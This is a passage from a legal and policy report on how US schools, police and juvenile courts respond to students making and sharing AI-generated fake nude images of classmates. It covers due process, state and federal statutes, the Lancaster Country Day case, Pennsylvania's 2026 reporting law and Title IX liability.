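Most of the cases concern phones that students used at school, but the boy in the example made his picture in his bedroom on Saturday. If he brings the phone to school on Monday, the wording of *T.L.O.* could allow a search, because it covers searches for evidence that a student has broken the law. But the Court relaxed the usual standard so that schools could keep order. If nobody at school has seen the picture and no school rule covers it, the principal would be doing police work without a warrant, and a judge might well refuse to apply *T.L.O.* If thirty classmates have the image, the school has its own reason to investigate.

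If the phone or laptop stays at home, the school cannot demand it. It can ask the parents, but if they refuse, only the police can obtain a warrant. Suspending the student for his parents' refusal would punish him for withholding something the school had no right to take. Some states, including Michigan since 2012, also bar schools from demanding passwords to personal accounts. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private schools, but their power over a device kept at home depends on what the parents agreed to.

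### Proof after the message has gone

Snapchat deletes most messages after people view them. When the deputy in Lafourche found nothing, the principal treated the lack of a picture as a reason to doubt the girls. "Kids lie a lot," she said at the hearing. But a failed search for disappearing messages is weak evidence that they never existed. The images had survived on phones or accounts that police could open only with a warrant. Police can also require a platform to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a court order, which is one reason to call them early.

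A school can decide a case without having the image file. School discipline requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and many districts ask only whether the conduct more likely than not happened. Accounts from three students who separately describe the same picture, sender and time may be enough.

The maker is usually the hardest person to identify. The evidence may be an app account, a payment or an upload log, none of which the school can get by itself, so the school should charge the student with what it can prove. In Lafourche, the bus video could show who was passing the images round but not who had made them, and detectives charged the boys with dissemination rather than creation. A student who says "I only forwarded it" has admitted spreading the image.

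A boy may also claim that the picture is real and that the girl took it herself. The school doesn't need to resolve this, because passing round a classmate's nude picture is harassment either way, and asking her to prove that the body isn't hers would humiliate her further. If the police need to know, they can often tell from the clothed photo that the tool started from, which has the same face and pose.

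Intent can still be hard to prove. Louisiana's 2024 crime requires an intent to harass, intimidate or coerce, according to KPEL. The state has since added a school rule, *Senate Bill No. 346* (2026), effective August 1, 2026. It forbids students and staff to use a deepfake against a student with intent to coerce or harass, or to spread or sell it maliciously. The rule has no limit on where the conduct happens, but it excludes media that clearly and visibly disclose throughout that the content is not real. A boy may say that he meant only to amuse his friends, so witnesses should record what he wrote or said when he showed them the picture.

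### Notice and a hearing

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that public schools must follow a fair procedure even for suspensions of ten days or less. The school must tell the student what it accuses him of and, if he denies it, explain its evidence and let him give his side. This hearing can be a conversation minutes after the incident, and the student normally has no right to a lawyer or to question witnesses. If his presence is dangerous or disruptive, the school can remove him first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable.

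The Court said that longer suspensions and expulsions may need more formal procedures, and state law sets most of the details. In Natchitoches, another Louisiana parish, a school official told the Natchitoches Parish Journal that families should get one letter about the hearing, another with the findings and a third on the right to appeal. A mother in the case he was discussing said some of the letters never came.

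A letter accusing a boy of misconduct should state the act, the date and the person depicted. "Inappropriate use of technology" is too vague because it could mean making a picture, sending it or showing it on a bus. The panel can rely on a written description of the picture so that nobody has to display it. The boy does not need to see the picture again to dispute that he sent it.

Witnesses may fear being named. In *Newsome v. Batavia Local School District* (1988), the Sixth Circuit held that a student facing expulsion had no right to learn the identities of the students who accused him or to question them. But the court found the hearing unfair because the superintendent had privately given the board new evidence that the student had no chance to answer. If the girl's family files a formal Title IX complaint, the federal rules add steps, including giving both families access to the evidence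 and using a decision-maker who did not investigate the case.

The boy's lawyer may tell him to say nothing at the school hearing because prosecutors could use his words in juvenile court. The school should therefore be able to prove its case without a confession. It does not have to wait for the juvenile case to finish. As the sheriff and superintendent pointed out, the police look for crimes and the district looks for breaches of its rules, under different standards of proof.

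### Expelling a girl who hit back

The Lafourche girl's hearing was held the same day detectives charged the first boy. The panel expelled her for a full semester, 89 school days, which she was to spend at an alternative school. She had no earlier disciplinary record.

The district's penalty took little account of what had provoked the girl or how often she had asked for help that day. Few people would object to some punishment, since she had hit the boy repeatedly on a bus and invited others to join in, and a school cannot let students settle complaints by fighting. The superintendent was right when he told the board, "Sometimes in life we can be both victims and perpetrators." The sheriff decided not to charge her over the same fight, based on the "totality of the circumstances."

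Louisiana's discipline rules may partly explain why she and the boy were treated differently. According to *Expulsions*, a Loyola University New Orleans manual for volunteer lawyers, schools there should reserve expulsion for serious offences involving weapons or drugs, or for cases in which someone has endangered students and staff. Stomping on a classmate fits that description more obviously than showing a picture does. A school board can also expel a student convicted of a felony, but the image offence is a misdemeanor because it carries at most six months in jail.

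*Goss* would have allowed a short suspension while the police finished examining the phones. Instead the girl went to the alternative school, where she began skipping meals and did none of her online work for several days. Her father said nobody noticed at first. He got her treatment for depression and anxiety. Louisiana requires schools to give a student awaiting an expulsion hearing access to classwork, but she could not concentrate on it.

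Her appeal reached the school board seven weeks later, on November 5. By then she could have returned on probation, but the district wanted to keep her out for another 12 weeks because she had missed assignments. The board let her return immediately, and she went back on November 7. She was on probation until January 29, 2026, with no sports, dances or clubs, and the expulsion stayed on her record. The family's lawyers said that November that they would sue the district in federal court. *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) reported the following March that the family was campaigning for new laws, but it did not mention a suit.

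### What the school can tell the victim

The principal refused to say at the hearing what discipline the boy would face, and the district cited the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records. The family's lawyer told CBS News that the boy had moved to another school without a suspension or expulsion. The superintendent told WBRZ that all violations meet "adequate, swift, and consistent consequences". Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the transfer was a punishment, a precaution or his family's choice.

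FERPA stops a school from giving reporters a student's disciplinary record, but it lets the school tell a victim more. The US Department of Education has long held that a school may tell a harassed student about a sanction that directly relates to her, such as an order to stay away from her or his removal from her bus. In a formal Title IX case, both students receive the written decision, including any sanction. A school can always tell her family what it is doing for her. An administrator who says only "we can't discuss other students" is telling her less than the law allows, and she may reasonably conclude that the school has done nothing.

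### A reporting protocol

Most of the failures on August 26 happened within about seven hours, so a protocol has to work within a school day. Jeff Wardle, principal of Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, told Banerji that he has an associate principal who can act quickly on reports. A sound protocol could run in this order:

1. A named administrator, or a deputy when that person is away, takes the student's account in her own words and lets her call home.
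2. The administrator tells everyone involved to stop sharing the image and not to save it, and reports it to the authorities where the law requires.
3. Staff separate the students before the next lesson they share, and check buses and lunch periods as well as classes.
4. Someone other than the girl's counselor interviews witnesses separately and dates every note. The counselor can then concentrate on supporting her.
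5. Before dismissal, the administrator calls her family with what the school has done, even if nobody has found a picture, and gives a time for the next call.
6. The case stays open until the school has followed up every named witness and learned whether the police found anything.

Step 5 matters most when the search has failed. On the afternoon of August 26, the girl texted her sister, "It's not getting handled", while the adults believed they were dealing with it.

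Wardle also holds "reentry meetings", where a suspended student and those he hurt talk before they share a classroom again. These may help after a quarrel between equals. But a girl whose classmate has shared a fake nude of her should be free to refuse to attend without giving a reason, and the school should have a way of bringing him back that doesn't depend on her forgiving him.

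## Referral to the police and juvenile court

A school that can't search a phone kept at home can still call the police. Criminal law applies at home as well as at school, and a prosecutor does not have to prove disruption or any other link to a school. The police can also pursue people outside the school's disciplinary authority. In November 2026, the FBI said that a Connecticut man had altered photos of students from Penn-Trafford, a school district in western Pennsylvania, to make explicit images, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Photos of Penn-Trafford students altered to create ‘inappropriate and explicit images’* (2026).

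The police can act only on a suspected crime, and what counts as a crime varies by state. Most students who make these images are minors, so their cases go to juvenile court, which exists mainly to rehabilitate young offenders.

### What each crime requires

Statutes on AI-generated intimate images differ in whether they punish making, keeping or sharing them, in whether the person shown must be under 18, and in what the offender must have known or intended. The last column of the table gives the earliest stage at which each statute can apply, from 1 (made and kept) to 4 (shown on the premises).

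| Law | Conduct | Person shown | State of mind | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, sexual abuse of children (Act 125 of 2024 added AI images) | Making, possessing or viewing | Under 18 | Intent or knowledge | 1 |
| Pennsylvania, dissemination of an intimate image (also Act 125) | Sharing | Any age | Intent to harass, annoy or alarm | 2 |
| Louisiana, 2023 law | Making or possessing | Under 18, engaged in sexual conduct | Knowledge that it is a deepfake | 1 |
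| Louisiana, 2024 law | Sharing or selling | Any age | Intent to harass, intimidate or coerce | 2 |
| New Jersey, 2025 law | Making or sharing | Any age | Purpose of furthering another offence, such as harassment | 1, with proof of that purpose |
| Florida, 2022 law, widened in 2025 | Making or sharing without consent | Any identifiable person | Wilfulness, plus malice for sharing | 1 |
| Federal CSAM statutes | Possessing, distributing, or making in order to distribute | Identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct | Knowledge | 1 |
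| TAKE IT DOWN Act, minors | Publishing online, or threatening to | Identifiable minor | Intent to humiliate, harass or degrade, or to arouse | 3, arguably 2 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adults | Publishing online without consent, or threatening to | Identifiable adult | Knowledge, with harm either intended or caused | 3, arguably 2 |

The victim's age matters most. If the girl in the example is 16, the boy may have committed a crime under Pennsylvania, Louisiana and federal law as soon as he made the picture, although courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects someone who only keeps such a picture at home. If she is 18, the Pennsylvania and Louisiana laws mostly apply only once he shares it. Pennsylvania's Act 35 of 2025 also makes it a crime to forge a person's digital likeness with intent to defraud or injure, but it would not cover a boy who made the picture for himself and never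 meant the girl to know.

Pennsylvania's definition of a sexual image is wider than the federal one, which may not cover a plain nude. The state definition includes nudity depicted for a viewer's sexual gratification, which describes the usual output of a nudify tool quite well.

Most of the difficulty with the laws on sharing is in proving intent. *Deep Fake Images and Sextortion*, a guide for families from Pennsylvania's Office of School Climate and Well-Being, says the state requires intent to "harass, annoy, or alarm another person". A boy who sends the picture to two friends and hopes the girl never hears of it can say he only meant to amuse them. That claim is much harder to believe if he posts it to thirty of her classmates. Prosecution is easier if the girl is a minor, because possession laws don't require any intent to hurt her.

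In Louisiana, two laws with very different penalties can apply to the same picture. A 2023 law carries five to twenty years in prison for making or possessing a deepfake of a minor engaged in sexual conduct. Detectives in Lafourche Parish instead used a 2024 law, under which the offense is only a misdemeanor. They may have doubted that a nude picture shows "sexual conduct", or thought a possible twenty-year sentence absurd for a middle-school boy.

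New Jersey and Florida have laws that protect both adults and children. New Jersey passed its law after a campaign by Francesca Mani, who was 14 when she learned in 2023 that boys at Westfield High School had made AI-generated nude images of girls there. In December 2023, police arrested two Miami boys aged 13 and 14 under Florida's 2022 law, apparently the first arrests of their kind in the country. Florida has since increased its penalties for digital exploitation (Zulkosky 2026, *Florida child protection laws*). Prosecutors elsewhere use broader child-exploitation offences. In North Carolina, a teenager faces several sexual exploitation charges over AI-altered pictures of girls (Littlehales 2026, *Parents*).

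The TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) created the first federal crime written for these images. It covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not creating one. Publishing carries up to three years in prison if the person shown is a minor and up to two if they are an adult. The provision on minors excludes images that already count as child sexual abuse material under federal law, so it mainly applies to nudes that don't meet that definition. The Act does not define "publish", and a defence lawyer would argue that a message to two friends isn't publication. It also doesn't cover someone who only shows the image on a phone, because the offender must use an online service.

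Federal prosecutors are unlikely to bring any of these charges against a schoolchild, because federal law generally leaves juveniles to the states. The exceptions are when a state lacks jurisdiction, declines the case or has no suitable programme, or when the crime is serious and of substantial federal interest. This protection doesn't cover an 18-year-old senior, who could face a mandatory minimum of five years for distributing CSAM under one federal provision. A separate federal offence for altered images of identifiable minors has no mandatory minimum.

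By March 2026, 46 states had laws addressing deepfakes, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen (Scolforo, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, Associated Press, 2026). Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had bills pending. The count covers deepfake laws in general, so some of them may not apply to a boy who makes a fake nude and keeps it. It leaves out older child-abuse statutes, which may cover altered pictures of minors even in states without a deepfake law.

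### Lancaster Country Day School

The fullest public record of such a case concerns a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In 2023 and 2024 two boys, then 14, collected pictures of girls from yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls and combined them with images of naked adults or of adults having sex.

In November 2023 someone sent an anonymous tip to Safe2Say Something, a line for students that the Pennsylvania attorney general's office runs. Staff there pass tips to the police or to the school concerned. A spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press that they had passed this one on, but didn't say which of the two received it (Fortune, 2024). The school's administrators learned of the images but did not report them to the police or to ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline.

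In May 2024, a mother told police that, according to her daughter, a fellow student was using AI to make girls at the school look nude. WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* cites court documents for this account. Some of the affected girls learned of the pictures that month. Others didn't know until November 2024, a year after the November 2023 tip, when investigators asked them to identify themselves. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick told Public Source that the boys had gone on to make pornographic videos of the girls during the six months before police got involved.

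Most of the high-school students walked out on November 8, and the school's leaders left soon afterwards. In early December the district attorney charged both boys in the juvenile system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) gives the main charge, sexual abuse, as 59 counts for each boy. One of them, who was 14 when he made the pictures, faced more than 230 counts in total. A statement from the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office lists his other charges as 59 counts each of dissemination, possessing child pornography and possessing obscene material showing a minor, along with conspiracy and several single counts.

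The case then went to the attorney general's Child Predator Section and took another fifteen months. On March 12, 2026, both boys, by then 16, admitted to 59 felony counts of manufacturing child sexual abuse material, to conspiracy and to a misdemeanor obscenity offence, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). Judge Leonard Brown found them delinquent, the juvenile court's equivalent of guilty.

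More than 100 students and parents came to the disposition hearing, the equivalent of sentencing, on March 25. Girls described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating at school and having to identify their own faces in pornography for detectives. One said she had "needed trauma therapy to even walk around my neighborhood". Another had confided in one of the boys about her pain before anyone knew he was involved. Both boys chose not to speak, and Brown said he had not heard either of them apologize.

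Brown gave each boy six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, barred them from contact with the victims, and ordered restitution. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* lists $12,000 towards the girls' counselling, but it is unclear whether that is the total or the amount from each boy. It comes to roughly $200 per victim if it is the total, or $400 if each boy owes it. Brown said adults would probably have been on their way to state prison. If the boys stay out of trouble, they can have the case expunged after two years.

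Accounts of the case differ on the number of victims. Scolforo gives about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18, plus other victims whom investigators had not identified. Downard (2026), in *Punishment handed down to Lancaster County teens who made AI-generated nude photos*, counts 48 students at the school and a dozen acquaintances, or 60 in total. The most likely reason for the difference is that one of the 60 was an adult, whose images could not support a charge of child sexual abuse. Pennycuick's article for local officials, *Protecting Children from Being Exploited by AI Technology*, gives 347 images and videos of 59 girls.

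Because the boys admitted the offences, no judge had to decide whether the old law covered what they did. Pennycuick sponsored Act 125 because prosecutors had told her that the existing child-abuse and revenge-porn laws didn't clearly cover AI images. The governor signed it in October 2024, but the Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after their conduct, so prosecutors had to charge the boys under the older wording. A defence lawyer, Heidi Freese, said the charges raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues" that another case would have to settle.

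### Why the school had broken no reporting law

Teachers, doctors and others who work with children are mandated reporters, whom the law requires to report suspected child abuse. The Lancaster administrators were mandated reporters and knew about the images but did not report them. The district attorney nonetheless found "no criminal failure" by any employee to report abuse as Pennsylvania law then defined it.

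The reason is an exemption for harm that one child does to another. Stalnecker, in *Lancaster Country Day AI incident moves lawmakers to push changes*, explains that such harm did not count as child abuse for reporting purposes unless it amounted to one of a few listed crimes. The list covered rape, other sexual assaults and indecent exposure, but not manufacturing child sexual abuse material. Teachers who knew about the pictures therefore did not have to call ChildLine when two 14-year-olds made them, though they would have had to if a 30-year-old coach had made the same pictures.

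Legislators may have created the exemption so that teachers wouldn't have to report every shove and kiss to a state hotline. They had last revised the reporting law substantially in 2014, after the conviction of the football coach Jerry Sandusky, when few people expected a pupil to produce hundreds of pornographic images at home. Act 125 then updated the criminal code but not the reporting law, so for two years a pupil could commit a felony that his teachers had no duty to report.

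The district attorney's finding meant only that the administrators had committed no crime by staying silent. They were free to call the police. The families have since sued the school (O'Brien, 2026, *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*).

In Bucks County in 2025, two public middle-school students made explicit deepfakes of 12 girls, and other students shared them. As in Lancaster, nobody reported the case to the police, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House*. KYW Newsradio's *Pa. lawmakers want to expand mandatory reporting requirements to cover AI deepfakes* reports that several districts delayed reporting because they didn't know how to handle such cases.

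### The reporting law of October 2026

Two bills competed to close the gap. The state Senate unanimously passed Pennycuick's Senate Bill 1050 in November 2025, and the House unanimously passed Representative Nikki Rivera's House Bill 2474 in May 2026. In June, Romeo and Knoll, two advocates for survivors, complained in *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection* (2026) that the only significant difference between the bills was whether schools would get another year to prepare. Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October 2026. The law includes provisions of Senate Bill 1050, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). It takes effect 90 days after signing, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), so schools will have to comply from late January 2027.

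The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026), in the version that Rivera introduced, closes the gap. It adds unlawful dissemination of an intimate image and sexual abuse of children to the list of crimes that teachers must report even when the offender is a child. It also separately requires mandated reporters to report whenever they have "reasonable cause to suspect the existence" of child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, whoever made it. The Department of Human Services, which runs ChildLine, must send each report to the police.

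The separate duty to report depends only on the picture. It applies even if a teacher doesn't know who made the image, where it was made, or whether anyone at school has seen it. If the boy's mother finds the image on Saturday and asks the principal for advice, the principal will have to report it, even though he almost certainly couldn't suspend the boy. Rivera said that teachers would no longer have to guess "whether the image that was created with AI is real or not". They will still have to judge the age of the person shown, because the duty does not cover a fake nude of a colleague or of an 18-year-old student.

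Teachers also have to know about the duty to report. Leslie Slingsby, who runs a child advocacy centre near Philadelphia, told Public Source before the bill passed that state-approved training for mandated reporters did not yet cover deepfakes. Staff who fail to report will probably rarely be punished. In October 2026 the Lancaster prosecutors reviewed how employees of another district had handled allegations of indecent exposure on a lacrosse team, an offence already on the list, and found no "willful violation", according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office's *Former teacher, three students charged in Manheim Central football team hazing* (2026).

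Elsewhere, a principal has to check how the state defines child abuse. Many states limit it to harm by a parent or another person responsible for the child's care, which leaves out a classmate. Others include the production or possession of abuse images by anyone. Parents in any state can go to the police without waiting for the school. WHYY's *‘Real world consequences’* reports on a public discussion with the governor, where one speaker recalled not knowing whom to call or whether to save a girl's phone and said, "We should have just gone directly to the police."

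### From police report to juvenile judge

If detectives think after investigating a report that a minor has committed a crime, they usually refer him to the juvenile court rather than charge him as they would an adult. Details vary by state, but most cases follow the same course:

1. An intake officer, often from the probation department, reviews the referral and may drop it, offer diversion or send it on. In serious cases the prosecutor may decide.
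2. The prosecutor files a petition that sets out the alleged offences. This takes the place of a criminal charge.
3. A judge holds an adjudication hearing, which is the equivalent of a trial. The boy has a right to a lawyer, to question witnesses and to stay silent, under the Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967), and the state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. In most states he has no right to a jury.
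4. If the judge finds the boy delinquent, a second hearing settles the disposition, which can range from a warning or probation to placement in a residential facility.

In Pennsylvania, before step 4, the judge must find both that the boy committed the act and that he needs treatment, supervision or rehabilitation. A boy who committed the act but needs none of these should go free without being found delinquent.

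Juvenile hearings are normally closed, but the Lancaster hearings were open because the charges would have been felonies for an adult, according to the attorney general's office. This allowed the girls to address the judge in front of the school community. It also allowed reporters to hear the details, and a girl who had hoped to put the pictures behind her could not prevent that.

Most states send people to adult court from age 18, so a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who forward the same picture could go to different courts. A judge can also transfer a younger teenager accused of a felony to adult court, usually from about age 14. Transfer is meant for teenagers whom the juvenile system can't rehabilitate, which would rarely describe a first offender who used a nudify tool.

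### Diversion

Diversion takes a case out of the usual process before a judge makes any finding. The boy agrees to conditions, such as counselling, community service, a class on consent and image abuse, or staying away from the girl. If he meets them, the case ends without a finding of delinquency, and if he doesn't, it can go back to court. In Pennsylvania, a probation officer can arrange an "informal adjustment" before a petition is filed, and a judge can approve a "consent decree" afterward. Both usually last about six months.

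Since 2012, New Jersey has had a programme for "sexting", the sending of nude pictures between teenagers. A juvenile accused over a nude or sexually suggestive picture of another juvenile can complete remedial education or counselling instead of facing prosecution, typically if he has no record and did not realize that he was committing a crime. Lawyers can argue over whether the programme's wording covers synthetic pictures, as they do over the word "photograph" in California's school code.

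Diversion is probably the best result available for the boy who sent one picture to two friends. It brings the police in early enough to find copies, gives the girl an enforceable no-contact condition, and leaves him with no finding on his record. It suits the Lancaster boys much less well, since they made hundreds of pictures over many months. Even so, their probation resembles a diversion agreement except for the finding of delinquency, and the girls waited two years and four months after the first tip for that outcome.

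### Records and registration

In most states, a juvenile record doesn't disappear automatically at 18. Someone has to apply to have it sealed, which hides it from most people, or expunged, which removes it. Until then, it can show up in checks for some jobs, licences and branches of the military, and a judge may consider it if the person offends again.

Federal standards ask states to register juveniles as sex offenders only if they were at least 14 and committed an offence comparable to aggravated sexual abuse, which means a violent or similarly grave assault. Image offences do not meet that threshold. Some states can register minors for a wider range of sexual crimes, sometimes at a judge's discretion, so a defence lawyer should check the state's rules before the accused minor admits anything. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down lifetime registration for juveniles in *In re J.B.*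 (2014) because the law presumed that they would reoffend and gave them no real chance to prove otherwise. None of the published accounts of the Lancaster disposition mention registration.

An 18-year-old faces much greater legal risk than a minor. Federal standards call for an adult convicted of possessing CSAM to register as a sex offender for 15 years, and one convicted of distributing it for 25. A senior who turns 18 in September and forwards a fake nude of a 16-year-old in October could still be on a registry in his forties.

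### Automatic referral or the school's judgement

The Lancaster case is a strong argument for automatic referral. Six months passed between the tip and the mother's report, and Pennycuick blames the delay for "six more months of agony". A principal can't tell from one picture how many more there are, and only the police can get a warrant to find out. Private schools and districts facing lawsuits also have reasons to keep the matter quiet. If the law requires referral, the girl's family doesn't have to persuade anyone to make it.

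The first objection to automatic reporting is its effect on the victim. Few of the targets in Thorn's survey had gone to the police, and some of the rest may have preferred to block the sender and move on. A student may not confide in her counselor if she knows the counselor must report whatever she says. Romeo and Knoll support automatic reporting, but they also describe victims who must tell their story to school officials, then detectives, then advocates, "each retelling reopening the wound".

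A victim's wish for privacy is a weaker reason not to report the images when she isn't the only victim. The Lancaster administrators could not have asked all 59 girls what they wanted, because nobody had yet identified them, and one girl can't decide for the other 58. If the image shows one person and has reached only two phones, her wishes should count for much more, and if she is an adult, the decision should be hers.

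Automatic referral also brings more children into the justice system, some of them for much less than the Lancaster boys did. House Bill 2474 as introduced covers real images as well as fakes. A counselor who learns that two 15-year-olds have swapped nude selfies would apparently have to report it, and each teenager would be treated as both victim and offender. American schools have long referred Black students to the police at higher rates than white students. A fixed rule removes the principal's bias from the first decision, but bias can still affect what police and prosecutors decide.

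Distinguishing reporting from prosecuting eases much of this disagreement. Under Pennsylvania's new law, a teacher must make a report, but nobody has to file a petition. The choice between a warning, diversion and a felony charge moves from a principal, who has seen one picture and has a school to protect, to an intake officer or prosecutor, who can find out how many there are. This makes sense for images of minors that have left the maker's phone. The rule is harder to defend when a parent has found the only copy and asked the school for help, because reporting it may discourage other parents from asking.

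A referral system can also reduce the burden on the victim. Child advocacy centres such as Slingsby's have one trained interviewer question the child while detectives and social workers watch, so that she tells the story once. If detectives need her to identify herself in an image, they can show her only the face. The school can help by not asking questions that the police will have to repeat.

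## When a school is liable for doing too little

A school still has a role while the police investigate, because the girl in the picture has to share classrooms with the boy who made it and with people who have seen it. If the school takes federal money, Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, can require it to use its power to deal with them. A school that knows students are sexually harassing her and does next to nothing may have to pay her damages. When the harassment began off premises, the dispute is mostly about how much of it took place in a setting the school controlled.

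### The test from *Davis v. Monroe*

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999). A mother in Georgia alleged that over about five months, a boy in her daughter's fifth-grade class tried to grope the girl, rubbed against her and made sexual remarks. The girl and her mother repeatedly reported it to teachers. More than three months passed before the school let her sit away from him. Her grades fell, and her father found a suicide note she had written. The boy pleaded guilty to sexual battery, but the mother said the school never disciplined him.

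The Court let the suit go ahead by five votes to four. Congress attached Title IX to federal money, so the law works somewhat like a contract, and a school must have had fair notice of what it could be sued for. It therefore pays only for its own misconduct. In this case that meant its decision to stay idle when it knew about the harassment. Apart from the school's federal funding, a victim has to prove four things:

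- A school official with authority to act actually knew about the harassment. It isn't enough that the school should have known.
- The school was deliberately indifferent, meaning that its response was clearly unreasonable given what it knew.
- The harassment was "so severe, pervasive, and objectively offensive" that it effectively barred her from some part of her education.
- The school had "substantial control over both the harasser and the context" of the harassment.

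Schools win many of these cases because deliberate indifference is hard to prove, and slowness or mistakes usually aren't enough to show it. The Supreme Court warned judges against second-guessing disciplinary decisions and held that a victim has no right to a particular punishment. In *I.F. v. Lewisville Independent School District* (2019), the Fifth Circuit ruled for a Texas district in a suit over a reported assault at a private party and the online abuse that followed, although the district had been slow to investigate.

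A single image may also not be severe enough to make a school liable. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Rules Monetary Damages Available For Peer Sexual Harassment* notes that damages are not available for "simple acts of teasing and name calling", and the Court doubted that Congress meant to cover one incident between two children. The girl's lawyer would argue that an image in a group chat leads to many incidents, because each classmate who forwards it or taunts her with it adds another. Education Law Center-PA's *Students' Rights & K-12 Schools' Obligations Under Title IX* (2026), a guide for Pennsylvania families, lists the number of people involved and the frequency of the conduct among the factors that count. Missed lessons and falling grades help show the effect on her education. Even if her grades hold steady, she may have a claim if she can no longer attend in person.

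The school's control over the context of the harassment is the hardest element to prove when a student makes the image at home. The Court based this requirement on the wording of Title IX, which protects students from discrimination "under" a school's program. The school's indifference must at least cause students to undergo harassment or leave them "liable or vulnerable" to it. That phrase helps a girl whose mother reports the image before she returns to school, because a principal who ignores the report leaves her exposed to harassment there.

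### The federal rules, from 2020 to now

The U.S. Department of Education enforces Title IX separately from private suits and can cut off a school's federal money. Its 2020 rule adopted most of the *Davis* test. Title IX defines a program as "all of the operations" of a school district (Nixon Peabody, 2020). For sexual harassment, the rule adds that a program includes locations, events and circumstances in which the school had substantial control over both the accused student and the context.

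That leaves some room for conduct off campus. Northeastern Junior College's *Title IX Training*, citing the department's published explanation of the rule, notes that the rule has no bright-line geographic test. Harassment on a field trip counts, and so does harassment through a school's laptops or network. The department thought the rule might also cover a student who harasses someone online from his own phone during class. A post he makes on that phone from home on a Sunday generally isn't covered.

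If a family files a formal complaint about conduct wholly outside the school's program, the school must dismiss it under Title IX but can still act under its own code of conduct. Education Law Center-PA advises families whose complaints are dismissed this way to ask for a bullying investigation instead. The Title IX rule's notice standard is stricter on schools than the one in *Davis*, because telling any employee of a K-12 school is enough. A girl who tells a cafeteria worker has put the school on notice under the rule, though perhaps not for a damages suit.

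The Biden administration's 2024 rule would have based a school's duty to respond on its power to punish. Its version of § 106.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations defined a school's program to include any conduct "subject to the recipient's disciplinary authority". A school would also have had to address a hostile environment in its program even if some of the conduct behind it happened elsewhere. If state law let the principal punish the Sunday night post, she would have had to respond to it. The rule required an effective response, whereas the 2020 rule forbids only a clearly unreasonable one.

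Critics objected that this contradicted the control test in *Davis*, according to the department's summary of public comments, which is available in AGORA, a database of AI-related laws and policies. The department replied that *Davis* limits when a victim can win damages, and that the government may ask more of schools as a condition of funding. That was a reasonable reading, since the Court had stressed that it was deciding a claim for damages. Other commenters wanted the rule to list AI technologies among its examples.

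No court settled the point about off-campus conduct. On January 9, 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky vacated the whole rule in *Tennessee v. Cardona*, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reported. The dispute was mainly about gender identity. The next month, the U.S. Department of Education confirmed in its *Title IX Dear Colleague Letter Enforcement of 2020 Regulations* (2025) that it would enforce the 2020 rule. By August 2026 it had proposed no replacement, according to Education Law Center-PA. The department has said that the change it intends concerns the definition of sex.

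A principal who looks up the rule may find the wrong one, because in August 2026 the government's online code (eCFR, *§ 106.44 Recipient's response to sex discrimination*) still carried the 2024 wording, including the duty to "respond promptly and effectively". Federal enforcement may also be weak. The National Education Association, a teachers' union that opposes the administration's policies, claimed in *Education Department rollback undermines Title IX protections* (2026) that the department's civil rights office has abandoned enforcement against sexual harassment. If that is even partly true, families have to rely more on private suits.

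### Harassment at home and what follows at school

Judges have usually considered off-campus harassment separately from its continuation at school. In *Rost v. Steamboat Springs* (2008), a Colorado case, several boys had sexually abused a girl with a disability, mostly away from school. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the district. It accepted that off-campus harassment can support a Title IX claim, but only if it has some connection to the school. It also found that leaving the investigation of off-campus conduct largely to the police was not clearly unreasonable.

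When a court excludes what happened off premises, the remaining harassment can look minor. In *Pahssen v. Merrill Community School District* (2012), the Sixth Circuit did not count a rape at a private home. The boy's conduct in settings the school controlled included shoving the girl into a locker and making obscene gestures, and the court did not think this was enough to make the school liable. A school's lawyer could similarly argue that a fake nude made off premises should not count, leaving only a few rude remarks in a corridor.

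It would be a mistake to consider the remarks apart from the picture, because their meaning depends on it. In *Logan v. Sycamore Community School Board of Education*, an Ohio girl had sent a nude photo of herself to a boyfriend. It spread to other students, who called her names at school for months, and she later killed herself. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the Title IX claim before trial. The photo came from outside school, as a fake nude made off premises would, but the abuse her parents complained about happened mostly in the building.

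A boy's presence at school may be enough to support a claim against the school, even if everything else he did to the girl happened off campus. In *Doe v. Derby Board of Education* (2006), a federal judge in Connecticut allowed a claim by a student whom a schoolmate had raped off campus during the summer, reasoning that having to see him at school every day could amount to harassment. A girl whose classmate has made a fake nude of her could argue the same, though a court might well find his presence less threatening than a rapist's.

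In two university cases, courts defined control more broadly. In *Feminist Majority Foundation v. Hurley* (2018), anonymous posters on the app Yik Yak had threatened and insulted students at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia. The Fourth Circuit found enough control, partly because people were posting on or near campus, some through the university's network. In *Brown v. State of Arizona* (2023), the full Ninth Circuit reversed a three-judge panel's ruling for a university whose football player had beaten his girlfriend at his off-campus house. The university had some control over the house because the player had needed his coaches' permission to live there, whereas a high school has no similar control over a pupil's bedroom.

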